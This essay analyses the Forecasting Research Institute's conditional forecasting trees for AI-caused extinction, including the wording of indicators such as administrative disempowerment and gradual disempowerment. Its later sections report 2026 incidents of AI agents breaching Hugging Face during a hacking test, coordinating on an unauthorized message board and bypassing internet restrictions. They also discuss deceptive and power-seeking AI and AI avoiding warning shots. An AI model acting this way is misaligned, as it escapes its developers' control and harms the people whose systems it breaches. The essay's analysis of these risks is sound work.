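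McCaslin then took 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment and looked for the closest platform question to each. The questions fully or mostly covered only two of the ideas, partly covered 12, and mostly or entirely missed 17. The largest gaps concerned AI systems that seek power and what AI developers think of the risk. The exact counts deserve little weight because they rest on McCaslin's judgment alone, and she had conducted nearly half of the interviews.

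The experts also liked to combine themes in one question, such as an AI disaster and a weak political response. Platform questions seldom do this. Separate forecasts for the two parts would not replace the combined question, because the implications of a disaster may depend on whether governments act on it.

### From single indicators to 16 scenarios

The same difficulty arises when several indicators go into one tree. Multiplying their separate effects can give the wrong result. In the earlier flood example, deep snow makes a flood 2.8 times as likely. If a sudden April thaw makes it about twice as likely, the two together need not make it 5.6 times as likely, because the effect of the thaw depends on the snow.

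The superforecasters' average relative risks for the four indicators in FRI's tree were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying their starting forecast of 0.25% by all four would put the probability of extinction above 350%, which is impossible.

The remedy is to list every combination of outcomes and ask about each one. With two indicators there are four combinations. The forecaster in the flood example might fill them in like this:

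| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Chance of flood if it happens | Contribution to overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep snow, sudden thaw | 10% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Deep snow, no sudden thaw | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| No deep snow, sudden thaw | 30% | 7% | 2.1% |
| Neither | 45% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 10% |

Exactly one scenario must happen, so the chances in the second column add up to 100%. As in her first tree, the weighted average of the forecasts is 10%. Here a flood is 5.5 times as likely as usual after both deep snow and a thaw, but no more likely than usual after deep snow alone.

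Combining rows can also turn the table back into a smaller tree. The two rows with deep snow have a combined chance of 25% and contribute 7 percentage points to the overall chance of a flood, so the chance of a flood after deep snow is 7/25, or 28%. That is the figure in her original tree, before she considered the thaw.

FRI used four indicators, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 scenarios:

- By 2030, AI systems cause administrative disempowerment.
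- By 2030, a panel of experts concludes that extinction-level pathogens are feasible, or will be, at a fairly low cost.
- By 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by taking control of a bank account.
- By 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people and the response is ineffective.

For each date, FRI meant to take the indicator with the highest average share of maximum VOI and the one that did best when it compared each forecaster's own answers. It made one exception, where the second rule would have selected high AI spending with little political attention to safety. FRI chose the power-seeking indicator instead because it had a higher average and held up better when FRI repeatedly resampled the answers. None of the differences between individual questions in the main survey was statistically significant,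 so another group of forecasters could easily have produced a tree with different indicators.

Seven superforecasters completed the survey between February and May 2024. Each received a personal spreadsheet with their earlier forecasts and gave two numbers for each of the 16 scenarios. FRI made sure that the scenarios' probabilities added up to 100% and showed each person the overall forecast that their answers implied.

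The group's present forecast of extinction, as implied by this survey, was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% (10.7 times its present level) if all four indicators occur and fall to a little under 0.3% (0.3 times its present level) if none occurs.

FRI also published a simplified tree with only two of the indicators, the pathogens and the million deaths. It merged the 16 scenarios into four, just as the snowy rows were merged above. In the worst branch, both indicators occur and the forecast rises from 0.94% to 6.21%. The group gave that branch only a 2.82% chance, but it contributes about 0.18 percentage points (2.82% × 6.21%), almost a fifth of the whole forecast. If neither indicator occurs, the forecast roughly halves.

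### How 0.25% became 0.94%

The superforecasters' tree starts from a mean forecast nearly four times the main survey's 0.25%, mostly because two people raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The remaining five who answered did not change theirs. In a group of seven, the 4.2% forecast alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to the mean. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the changes may have been due to events in the intervening months or to thinking through 16 scenarios.

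Those two changes do not account for the full increase. Even if the one superforecaster who dropped out had forecast zero, the mean of the remaining seven would be only about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably comes from how FRI combined the answers. For each scenario, it averaged the seven estimates of the scenario's probability, separately averaged the seven forecasts of extinction, and then worked with the two averages.

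Multiplying group averages can give a different result from averaging people's overall forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a scenario a 1% chance and puts extinction at 10% if it happens. Another gives it a 19% chance but thinks extinction would then be impossible. The scenario adds 0.1 percentage points to the first person's overall forecast and nothing to the second's, for an average of 0.05 points. But the average chance of the scenario is 10% and the average forecast of extinction if it happens is 5%, which multiply to 0.5%, ten times as much. The multipliers in FRI's tree therefore describe a composite forecaster, whose views may not match those of anyone in the group.

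### Why the experts have no tree

The experts never rated the 16 scenarios, so FRI instead drew a diagram showing three indicators they had rated highly, side by side: administrative disempowerment by 2030, a power-seeking AI by 2050, and no AGI that experts trust to be safe by 2070. Each indicator has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch.

FRI calculated the percentages at the ends of these branches by multiplying the mean forecast of all 11 experts, about 17%, by the average relative risk from the four to six people who had rated each indicator. The average relative risk was 1.9 for administrative disempowerment, which gives about 32%, and 0.6 for no shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050, which gives about 10%.

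In a true conditional tree, the 2050 branches would extend from the 2030 branches, with one forecast for a world with both administrative disempowerment and a power-seeking AI, and another for a world with only the first. The experts never gave such forecasts, and because each answered a random selection of questions, the three parts of the diagram do not come from the same group of people. The diagram can be read one indicator at a time, but finding out what the experts would think after two of these events would require asking them.

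## Loss of human administrative control as an indicator

Administrative disempowerment is the only 2030 indicator in both the superforecasters' tree and the experts' diagram. An expert whom FRI calls CX proposed it. In the prompt that McCaslin and colleagues published, AI takes away many people's control over some important part of their lives, for example by blacklisting them. CX added that this would cause significant harm and that the response would be inadequate, such as a clumsy workaround or "security theater", measures that look protective but protect no one.

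The same interview also produced the questions about a million deaths and about the absence of an AGI that experts trust. Each of the three questions ranked first for its period in at least one group's ratings, so a good part of the study's results depends on ideas that one person gave in an hour.

### Five ways to reach a "yes"

FRI's finished question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems cause at least one of five kinds of harm in any one country.

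| What people lose | Threshold | Duration | FRI's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | At least 1% of the population cannot reach all or a "non-trivial fraction" of their financial assets, or domestic entities cannot reach assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year or more | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020; several Chinese banks froze over $5 billion in 2022, for at least nine months |
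| Voting | In a liberal democracy, at least 5% of voting-age citizens cannot cast a vote or have their votes thrown out | One national election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction |
| Movement | More than 3% of residents face travel bans or lose documents such as a passport or driving license | At least 3 months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016 |
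| Internet | More than 10% of the population lose access to the internet, or to parts or functions of it that are not illegal at the time | At least 3 months | (none) |
| Housing or work | More than 5% of citizens face legal limits on housing or jobs of a certain type or in a certain area | At least a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

Most of the thresholds are well above the real cases FRI chose for comparison. The sex offender registry would have to be about 25 times as large to reach 5%. China's GDP in 2022 was roughly $18 trillion, so 0.5% would have been about $90 billion, or 18 times what the banks froze. The British figure is much closer. If each of the 800,000 accounts belonged to a different person, the banks affected just over 1% of the population. But the freezes would also have had to last a year, and AI would have had to impose them.

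The thresholds are percentages with no minimum number of people, so a small event in a small country can count. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants, so a year-long freeze on the savings of 100 of them would be enough. If AI systems instead froze the savings of 0.9% of people in every country, more than 70 million people would lose access to their money and the answer could still be "no".

The durations also make the effective deadline earlier. If "by 2030" means before January 1, 2030, a year-long freeze would have to begin by the start of 2029.

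### What the wording would count

Suppose a bank's fraud-detection AI develops a fault and locks 2% of a country's people out of their savings. The event does not count toward this indicator if the bank restores access after three weeks, but it does if a botched repair and lawsuits keep the accounts frozen for a year. It would count even though the AI never sought power and the bank could have switched it off at any time. Forecasters would learn much more about the bank than about whether AI can escape human control.

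Suppose the government of a liberal democracy uses AI to identify opposition supporters and strike them from the electoral roll, so that 6% of voting-age citizens cannot vote. This probably counts too, even though officials fully control the AI and use it to take power away from other people. A judge might still be unsure whether the AI was "responsible", since officials chose the targets and could have done the same thing more slowly with a spreadsheet. The criteria don't define "responsible" or how sophisticated software must be to qualify as an AI system.

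The same purge in a dictatorship would not count, because the voting criterion covers only liberal democracies. The internet criterion has a similar gap, since it would seem to exclude a government that outlaws a news site before using AI to block it, but could include one that blocks the site without changing the law. A child protection policy might also meet the internet criterion by accident if social media sites use AI to estimate users' ages and shut out everyone under 16, which could easily affect more than a tenth of the population.

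An AI that acts against its operators may not count toward the indicator. If a tax agency's AI locked officials out of the payment system and resisted removal for two months before engineers shut it down, that would be a clear loss of control, but nobody would have been without their assets for a year. The asset criterion also covers only AI systems that someone in the affected country has deployed or contracted, so its wording would seem to exclude an AI that escaped from a foreign company and froze a whole nation's bank accounts.

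So the criteria do not separate loss of control from deliberate repression or bad software. They specify how many people must lose something and for how long, but not whether anyone intended the loss. A question about loss of control could instead require that the AI's operators tried to restore access and failed for, say, 30 days. That would exclude the voter purge, which the government does not want to undo, and include the tax agency case.

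FRI also posted a slightly different version of the question publicly on Manifold. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* omits the restriction to domestic AI systems and requires credible sources to report the event. Five traders had put the probability at 34%. One reader there objected that most people would take the phrase to mean something closer to AI taking over a national government, perhaps by blackmail or force. CX had described something less dramatic, but an official who hears that experts see a 37% chance of "administrative disempowerment" by 2030 may still picture an AI coup, even though a year of wrongly frozen accounts would count.

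### Why it came first in both groups

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated it | 8 | 5 |
| Mean probability by 2030 | 16% | 37% |
| Mean relative risk | 13 | 1.9 |
| Mean share of maximum VOI | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Rank among 2030 questions | 1st of 8 | 1st of 7 |

The superforecasters' result depends on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, which is half of their overall 0.1% estimate, so learning whether the event would happen would be valuable to them.

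The other seven gave the event an average probability of 18%, and their average relative risk was 1. Three would not change their forecast and one would lower it. The published average of 13 therefore comes almost entirely from one respondent's hundredfold update, because (100 + 7 × 1) / 8 = 13.4. Without that respondent, the group's mean share of maximum VOI falls to about 0.5%, which would rank the question around fifth among the eight for 2030.

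McCaslin and colleagues checked whether the extreme answer was a typing error and concluded that it was probably genuine, but it was not very stable. In the one-minute round two months earlier, with the same wording, the same person's answers gave the question 1.8% of maximum VOI, compared with 25% in the main survey. The same person's value for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2% after FRI rewrote that question.

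The respondents may also have had different events in mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues suggest in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on FRI's adversarial collaboration, that someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming version of an indicator, while a skeptic imagines one that only technically meets the criteria. The five criteria here are broad enough to allow both. A forecaster who thinks of faulty bank software might give the event 18% and see no reason to worry more about extinction if it happened, while one who thinks of an AI seizing control of the banks might give it 0.5% and become very worried if it happened. This would explain why the person who thought the event so unlikely also found it so alarming, though FRI's data cannot confirm it.

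The experts agreed with one another more than the superforecasters did. They also had an outlier, who gave the event a 5% chance and a relative risk of 3, but the other four averaged about 45% and 1.6. When FRI compared each person's own answers, the question ranked first among the 2030 questions for the experts and third for the superforecasters.

The question ranked first for 2030 among the experts, but only fifth of the 13 questions in their survey by share of maximum VOI. Its share was 1.26%, far below the 14.71% for the absence of a trustworthy AGI by 2070.

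### Why a warning shot could move the forecast either way

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study on a public forum, a reader named Will Aldred was surprised that its diagram of the experts' results showed extinction as more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment happened as if it did not. Aldred accepted that a warning shot would be evidence of more dangerous AI, but he thought it might also lead politicians, AI developers and the public to take the danger seriously, which could lower the risk overall. He did not think it obvious which effect would be larger.

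A made-up example with 100 equally likely futures shows how the two effects combine. AI is dangerous in 30 of them and safe in the other 70. Half of the dangerous futures end in extinction unless people respond to a warning. Administrative disempowerment happens in 18 of the dangerous futures and 14 of the safe ones.

| | Futures | Extinctions if nobody responds | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
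| Disempowerment happens | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| It does not happen | 68 | 6 | 9% |

If public alarm then prevents five of the nine extinctions, four remain among the 32 futures, or 12.5%. Even with this very successful response, extinction is still more likely than in the futures without a warning. The response would have to prevent seven of the nine for the event to lower the forecast. An expert can therefore expect a strong reaction and still estimate a relative risk above 1.

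Aldred also pointed out that the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at avoiding warning shots. If they behave well until nobody can stop them, administrative disempowerment would happen in fewer of the dangerous futures. It would then be weaker evidence of danger, and its absence would be less reassuring.

FRI replied that experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful reaction, or might think it especially hard to recover from. Both explanations are plausible. People who have lost their vote, their money or their internet access have fewer ways to demand change than voters do after a plane crash. Wrongly frozen accounts may also look like an ordinary banking scandal, and lead to new banking rules without making anyone more careful about advanced AI.

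FRI's reply also mentioned the adversarial collaboration, in which concerned participants would lower their forecast after "escalating warning shots", two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. That seems to support Aldred's point about galvanizing a response, but Rosenberg and colleagues list two sets of forecasts under that name, and the concerned group's median rises in one and falls in the other. Both sets are forecasts of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

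| Event by 2030 | Concerned group: if it happens / if not | Skeptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots ("Platform" version) | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Escalating warning shots (other version) | 37% / 23% | 0.32% / 0.1% |
| A single warning shot | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.1% |

FRI's reply mentioned only the fall to 17%. The results for the other version and the single warning shot both go in the opposite direction, so the collaboration gives little support to the idea that concerned experts generally see warning shots as good news. The group had only 11 members, and they gave escalating warning shots a 5% chance in one version and 9% in the other. Its members may not have thought very carefully about what they would believe after an event they did not expect.

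The skeptics' median rose in every case. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they typically gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI but would respond to real demonstrations of danger. For someone who starts at 0.1%, a series of mass killings by AI would mostly be evidence that such things can happen at all, and that evidence could easily outweigh any benefit from new safety laws.

These forecasts do not separate an event's effect on the risk from what the event indicates about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants estimated how high they would believe the risk to be after learning that an event had happened, not how much the event itself would change the risk. For example, a new safety law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act. A forecaster could therefore support the law and still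 be more worried if it passed.

CX's original idea avoided much of this difficulty because the prompt specified that the response would be inadequate. FRI left that condition out of the final wording, although it kept a similar one in the question about a million deaths. Asking about administrative disempowerment twice, once with a strong response and once with a weak one, would show how much of the experts' concern depends on what people do afterwards.

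### Losing influence without a warning shot

People could also lose control slowly, without any single event that forecasters would recognize as a warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI seeks power or betrays its operators.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on human work, which gives companies and states a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, workers receive around 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

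If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for most human work, people lose influence over companies and governments. Workers lose wages, so they have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what they want. Strikes achieve little when employers can replace the strikers with software. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens productive or represent them well. Companies that insist on human oversight fall behind those that do not. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the process.

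Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

FRI's criteria would miss most of this. A relatively disempowered person could still have a bank account, a passport, a vote and fast internet. If AI took 30% of all jobs by doing them more cheaply, the employment criterion would not apply, because it covers only legal restrictions. The housing criterion would not apply either if AI-run companies bought up land until ordinary people could not afford a home.

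David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, gave a historical parallel in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats had land and political connections, but they mostly failed to share in the wealth that industry created. A forecaster who asked in 1750 whether anyone would confiscate 1% of their estates would have been watching the wrong indicator.

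Elections could lose their influence in a similar way. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely increasingly on AI advisers, which may improve government at first. Voters who fear for their jobs will elect candidates who promise to protect those jobs, but competition with other countries will leave the winners little power to slow automation. Everyone who wants to vote still could, so the voting criterion would never be met.

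The process might trigger FRI's question, but perhaps only at a late stage. Duvenaud argues that governments tolerate protest partly because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all day, and that they let people move freely because the economy needs them to get to work. If 30% or 40% of the population had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments might restrict their movement or internet access, and AI would make this easier. A judge would probably see these restrictions as deliberate repression. But Duvenaud thinks the officials would be under pressure from competition with less tolerant states, so it is not always possible to separate repression from a wider loss of human control.

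There are good reasons to doubt parts of this story. Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits should make them richer than ever. Duvenaud conceded that people might keep a small share of a huge economy forever, and that he had no decisive argument that they would lose it. But he claimed they would be very vulnerable as owners of an economy they neither ran nor understood.

Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is far broader than FRI's threshold of a population below 5,000. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could lead to extinction, but billions of people might also live on with little influence. FRI's ultimate question would then resolve "no", so even a perfect indicator for it might give no warning of that future.

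### Measuring a slow decline

Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment. The summary of Duvenaud's interview lists a proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index among several emerging projects. The index would define how much agency people have and track how much they are losing. Duvenaud describes research in this area as still in its "beta" stage.

An index could record a gradual decline, such as from 60 to 55 to 50, while a yes-or-no question would show no change until the figure crossed a threshold. The share of GDP that goes to workers is an obvious candidate because it has stayed close to 60% in the United States for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. But a fall would not always mean that people had lost influence, since if most households owned shares in AI companies, they could maintain their spending even as their wages shrank. An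 index would therefore need several measures, and its makers would have to decide how much weight to give a lost vote compared with a lost wage.

Forecasters could turn such an index into a forecasting question, such as whether workers' share of US GDP will fall below 50% by 2035. They would then need to give conditional forecasts to find out whether the answer would change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. An early result from the adversarial collaboration is discouraging, because the question of whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value of information for the median member of either group. But growth can rise whether people are gaining influence or losing it, so a measure of who earns and spends the money might be more informative.

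## The other proposed indicators and where they stand

FRI's forecasters rated 14 indicators besides administrative disempowerment. McCaslin and colleagues published these averages for the skeptical superforecasters and the concerned experts:

| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters: probability | Relative risk | Share of maximum VOI | Experts: probability | Relative risk | Share of maximum VOI |
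|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | – | – | – |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| An AI deceives its developers | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| AI becomes involved in nuclear weapons control | 2030 | 18% | 1.5 | 0.68% | – | – | – |
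| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| AI buys goods without human involvement | 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| AI arms race with no clear winner | 2030 | 39% | 1.0 | 0.26% | 38% | 1.1 | 0.37% |
| AI does executives' jobs, or research becomes far more productive | 2050 | 21% | 1.3 | 0.26% | 46% | 1.2 | 1.12% |
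| An AI passes a long Turing Test* | 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% | 57% | 0.8 | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence* | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |
| No AGI that experts trust to be safe | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
| High AI spending, little political attention to safety | 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| Charity, honest government or democracy declines | 2050 | 31% | 1.0 | 0.26% | 43% | 0.9 | 0.25% |

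The two questions with an asterisk come from Metaculus. Only superforecasters rated the questions about a million deaths and nuclear weapons.

### How much the ranking means

The order of the questions is only suggestive, since no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, because enough comparisons will produce some large gaps by chance. The gap closest to significance was between the experts' scores for the absence of a trustworthy AGI (14.71%) and the decline of institutions (0.25%), with a corrected p-value of .638. Six questions make 15 pairs, so if they corrected for all of them, the original p-value was about .04.

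The experts gave similar average answers about a trustworthy AGI (46% and a relative risk of 1.5) and a power-seeking AI (54% and 1.4). For a forecaster who started at 17%, those answers would produce scores of about 5% and 4%, but the published scores are 14.71% and 3.00%. FRI scored each person's answers before averaging, so one person whose forecast depended heavily on a question could raise its score a lot. With only five or six people per question, the gap may reflect who answered more than it reflects the questions.

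FRI posted four of its indicators on Metaculus and Manifold in August 2024: administrative disempowerment, deep learning revenue, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and the response to a million deaths. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* still listed both possible answers to all four, which suggests that none had resolved there. FRI didn't post the others, so for now, readers have to compare each indicator's wording with the news to tell whether it has happened.

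### Harm and misbehavior

The question about a million deaths has the highest score among superforecasters and the lowest probability in the table. It resolves "yes" if AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050, in one incident or in related incidents within a year, and an expert panel finds that nobody in nominal control of the systems intended the deaths. The panel must also find, within two years, that the world's response has reduced the probability of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%.

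The question's score depends mostly on one superforecaster, but it was at least stable, at 6.82% in the one-minute round and 6.34% later.

The wording excludes some disasters that would alarm most people, such as a pandemic that terrorists started using AI, because the deaths would be intentional. The 10% is also ambiguous, since it could mean a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If new safety rules cut the chance of a repeat from 8% to 1%, they would remove most of the risk, but a judge who read the 10% as percentage points would have to call them ineffective because the drop is only seven points.

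This indicator is clearly unmet. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, published in October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper discusses a much smaller disaster, an AI-enabled terrorist attack with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The article treats even that as a future event. FRI's public version of the question covers only whether the response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people, so it gives no probability for the deaths themselves.

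The question about a power-seeking AI has a lower score but depends less on one person. When FRI repeatedly resampled the superforecasters' answers, this question beat the other later questions in 87% of comparisons, more than any of its rivals. "Yes" requires developers to try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, which must have cost at least $5 million to develop, after it does any of the following on its own:

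- acquires a large amount of computing power
- opens or takes over a bank account or crypto wallet
- tries to manipulate people into acting for it
- gets into the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquires, takes over or interferes with weapons
- tries to spread copies of itself or get around limits on its activities
- carries out a cyberattack

Several events in 2026 come close to this description. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company discovered the agents' likely role on July 20 and moved to contain them. In September,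 another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company stopped the training run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year, and that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models.

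Cyberattacks and getting around developers' limits are both on FRI's list, and OpenAI's leading models almost certainly cost more than $5 million to develop. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which most people wouldn't call seeking power. But FRI's criteria list behaviors without specifying motives.

The remaining doubt is whether OpenAI tried to "disable" its systems. Containing agents and stopping a training run would count in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI kept its models and said it would resume training once it had better safeguards, and FRI's wording leaves open whether a temporary stop is enough. On a plain reading, the indicator looks met about 24 years before its deadline, though a strict judge could require a permanent shutdown.

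Before these events, forecasters on both public sites, Metaculus and Manifold, already thought a "yes" was likely on *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*. Twelve people on Metaculus gave it 70% in October 2024, and eight traders on Manifold gave it 66% in May 2025. There is no sign that either site has resolved the question since the July breach.

A "no" on this question would offer only limited reassurance, because the criteria depend on what developers do as well as on what the AI does. If an AI sought power and its developer didn't notice, or noticed but kept it running because it was profitable, the case would not count as a "yes".

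The question about deception is easier to satisfy than FRI's short summary suggests. The summary mentions a costly incident, but the full wording offers three ways to reach "yes" by 2030, and only one involves damage:

- An inquiry finds that a system from one of the top three AI companies deceived its developers or operators, or may have done so.
- Such a system causes at least $10,000 in damage, and a panel concludes that it was hiding its plans or deceiving people about them.
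- A leading AI company reports that one of its own state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively.

The last of these seems to have been met. OpenAI's December 2024 safety report on its o1 model flagged a small share of the model's answers as deceptive. The criteria don't require anything more serious than answers in a test, though a judge might want it. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents communicated on a message board that nobody had authorized, and OpenAI took about a week to connect them to the attack. FRI counts passive concealment as deception, so a judge could count this too, but the delay doesn't prove that the agents hid anything from their developers.

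This ease probably explains why the experts gave the event a 66% chance and a relative risk of only 1.1. They already expected it, so they would learn little if it happened. The superforecasters thought it half as likely and, on average, would have roughly tripled their risk forecast if it happened.

### Capability and money

Superforecasters also found rapid growth in AI revenue fairly informative. For the answer to be "Yes", at least one of four named market research firms must report that revenue from deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI, at least doubled over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030. That means growth of at least about 41% a year, or more than elevenfold over seven years.

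OpenAI has grown much faster than that. Its annualized revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). By August 2026 it was over $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). These figures suggest that the indicator is on track, but they cover only one company, and the market research firms may define deep learning differently.

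Rapid growth now also makes later doublings harder. If revenue grew tenfold by 2027 and then only 80% in the next two years, it would be 18 times its 2023 level, but the question would still resolve "no". This may be why public forecasts stayed below 50% during a boom. Three traders on Manifold's *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* put the chance at 25% in April 2025. On Metaculus' question of the same title (2024), 29 forecasters put it at 40% in November 2025, after a move of 20 points in a week. Metaculus expects to resolve the question in July 2030, and only a "no" could become clear earlier.

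Autonomous purchasing, one of two questions FRI picked at random, surprisingly ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions, while the superforecasters' average relative risk for it was 1.0. The experts possibly ranked it so high because companies would have to trust AI systems with money and let them act without approval. An expert who worries about AI acquiring resources may see that as a step towards losing control, while a superforecaster may see it as a more efficient way to order goods.

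Chance may be a better explanation, since only four experts rated the autonomous purchasing question. Its score of 0.98% was only slightly higher than the 0.85% for the question about deceptive AI. When FRI compared each expert's rating with that person's other ratings, autonomous purchasing came fourth among the 2030 questions. Some of the experts who happened to receive it probably gave high ratings in general.

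The question resolves "yes" by 2030 in any of three cases:

- A senior executive at a company that makes or sells goods, with at least $500 million in annual revenue, says that AI performs at least 40% of its purchasing functions autonomously.
- A representative survey of chief executives finds that S&P 500 companies make an average of 10% of their purchases through AI, without direct human involvement.
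- Products designed to make complex, novel purchasing decisions autonomously reach $10 billion in revenue or a million users.

Each case is hard to judge from the news. A single executive's remark could settle the matter, but FRI counted 1,922 listed companies with sales of at least $1 billion in 2013, so a judge would have to follow thousands of executives. Someone would have to run the survey. A million users is a low threshold for a consumer product, but the wording does not specify which products count. A shopping assistant that finds a pair of shoes and waits for its user to approve the payment is not deciding autonomously, while one that restocks a kitchen every week without asking is autonomous but makes decisions that are hardly complex or novel. The indicator therefore cannot be judged for now, and FRI did not post it on either public site.

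The pathogen question divided the groups in the opposite way. It was the 2030 question that superforecasters most agreed was informative, although no individual gave it more than 5.2% of maximum VOI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from asking only about the conditions for a disaster, so that forecasters did not have to guess whether anyone would want to cause one.

After a "yes", the experts would lower their forecast of extinction from AI to 0.8 times its present level. FRI gives no reason. Some experts may have thought cheap pathogens would make people more likely to cause a catastrophe before AI did. But that could explain only a small fall, and with only five answers, the result could be noise.

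A panel's opinions decide this question, so no news event can settle it. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that there had been no major biological or chemical terrorism incident involving AI so far, and that the danger is more uncertain than in cybersecurity because there is less open research on it. Neither point would make the answer "no". A panel could decide that such a pathogen is feasible before anyone has tried to make one.

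### Alignment

If there is no trustworthy AGI by 2070, the experts would raise their forecast of extinction by half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. This is the only indicator in the table for which a "yes" would, on average, make superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have assumed that a world without trustworthy AGI would most likely have no AGI at all.

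A made-up example shows how the same answer can move two people in opposite directions. Both consider three possible futures for 2070:

| | No AGI | AGI that experts do not trust | AGI that experts trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic: chance of this future | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| Skeptic: chance of extinction in it | 0.05% | 0.7% | 0.28% |
| Concerned expert: chance of this future | 6% | 40% | 54% |
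| Concerned expert: chance of extinction in it | 2% | 29% | 10% |

The skeptic's overall forecast of extinction is about 0.25% and the expert's is about 17%. Both think an untrusted AGI is the most dangerous possibility. If they learn that there is no trusted AGI, they can rule out the last column. The skeptic is then left mostly with futures without AGI, so the forecast falls to 0.2%, while the expert is left mostly with futures with an untrusted AGI, so the forecast rises to about 25%.

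The title of FRI's question fits this explanation better than its wording does. The question resolves "yes" unless some AI system meets four conditions. Two of them measure ability, one with a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects and the other with a set of programming problems. The system must score 90% overall on the exam, with at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on the programming problems on the first attempt. The largest version of GPT-3, an early language model, had scored 43.9% on the exam. The required scores are demanding, but few people would bet that no AI will reach them by 2070.

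The other two conditions concern safety. A panel must agree that the system does well on the best available alignment tests, and FRI also requires a survey of leading safety researchers. The median researcher must be at least 75% confident that the system is aligned and not pretending to be, and fewer than one in ten can be less than 50% confident. A small group of doubters could therefore keep an excellent system from qualifying. Superforecasters who read the criteria closely may have had another reason not to worry much about a "yes", because they may have thought it would mostly show that some researchers are hard to convince.

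This indicator is undecided and will probably remain so for a long time. It cannot resolve "yes" before 2070, though it could resolve "no" earlier if a system met all four conditions. After the breaches of 2026, safety researchers seem unlikely to reach that level of agreement soon.

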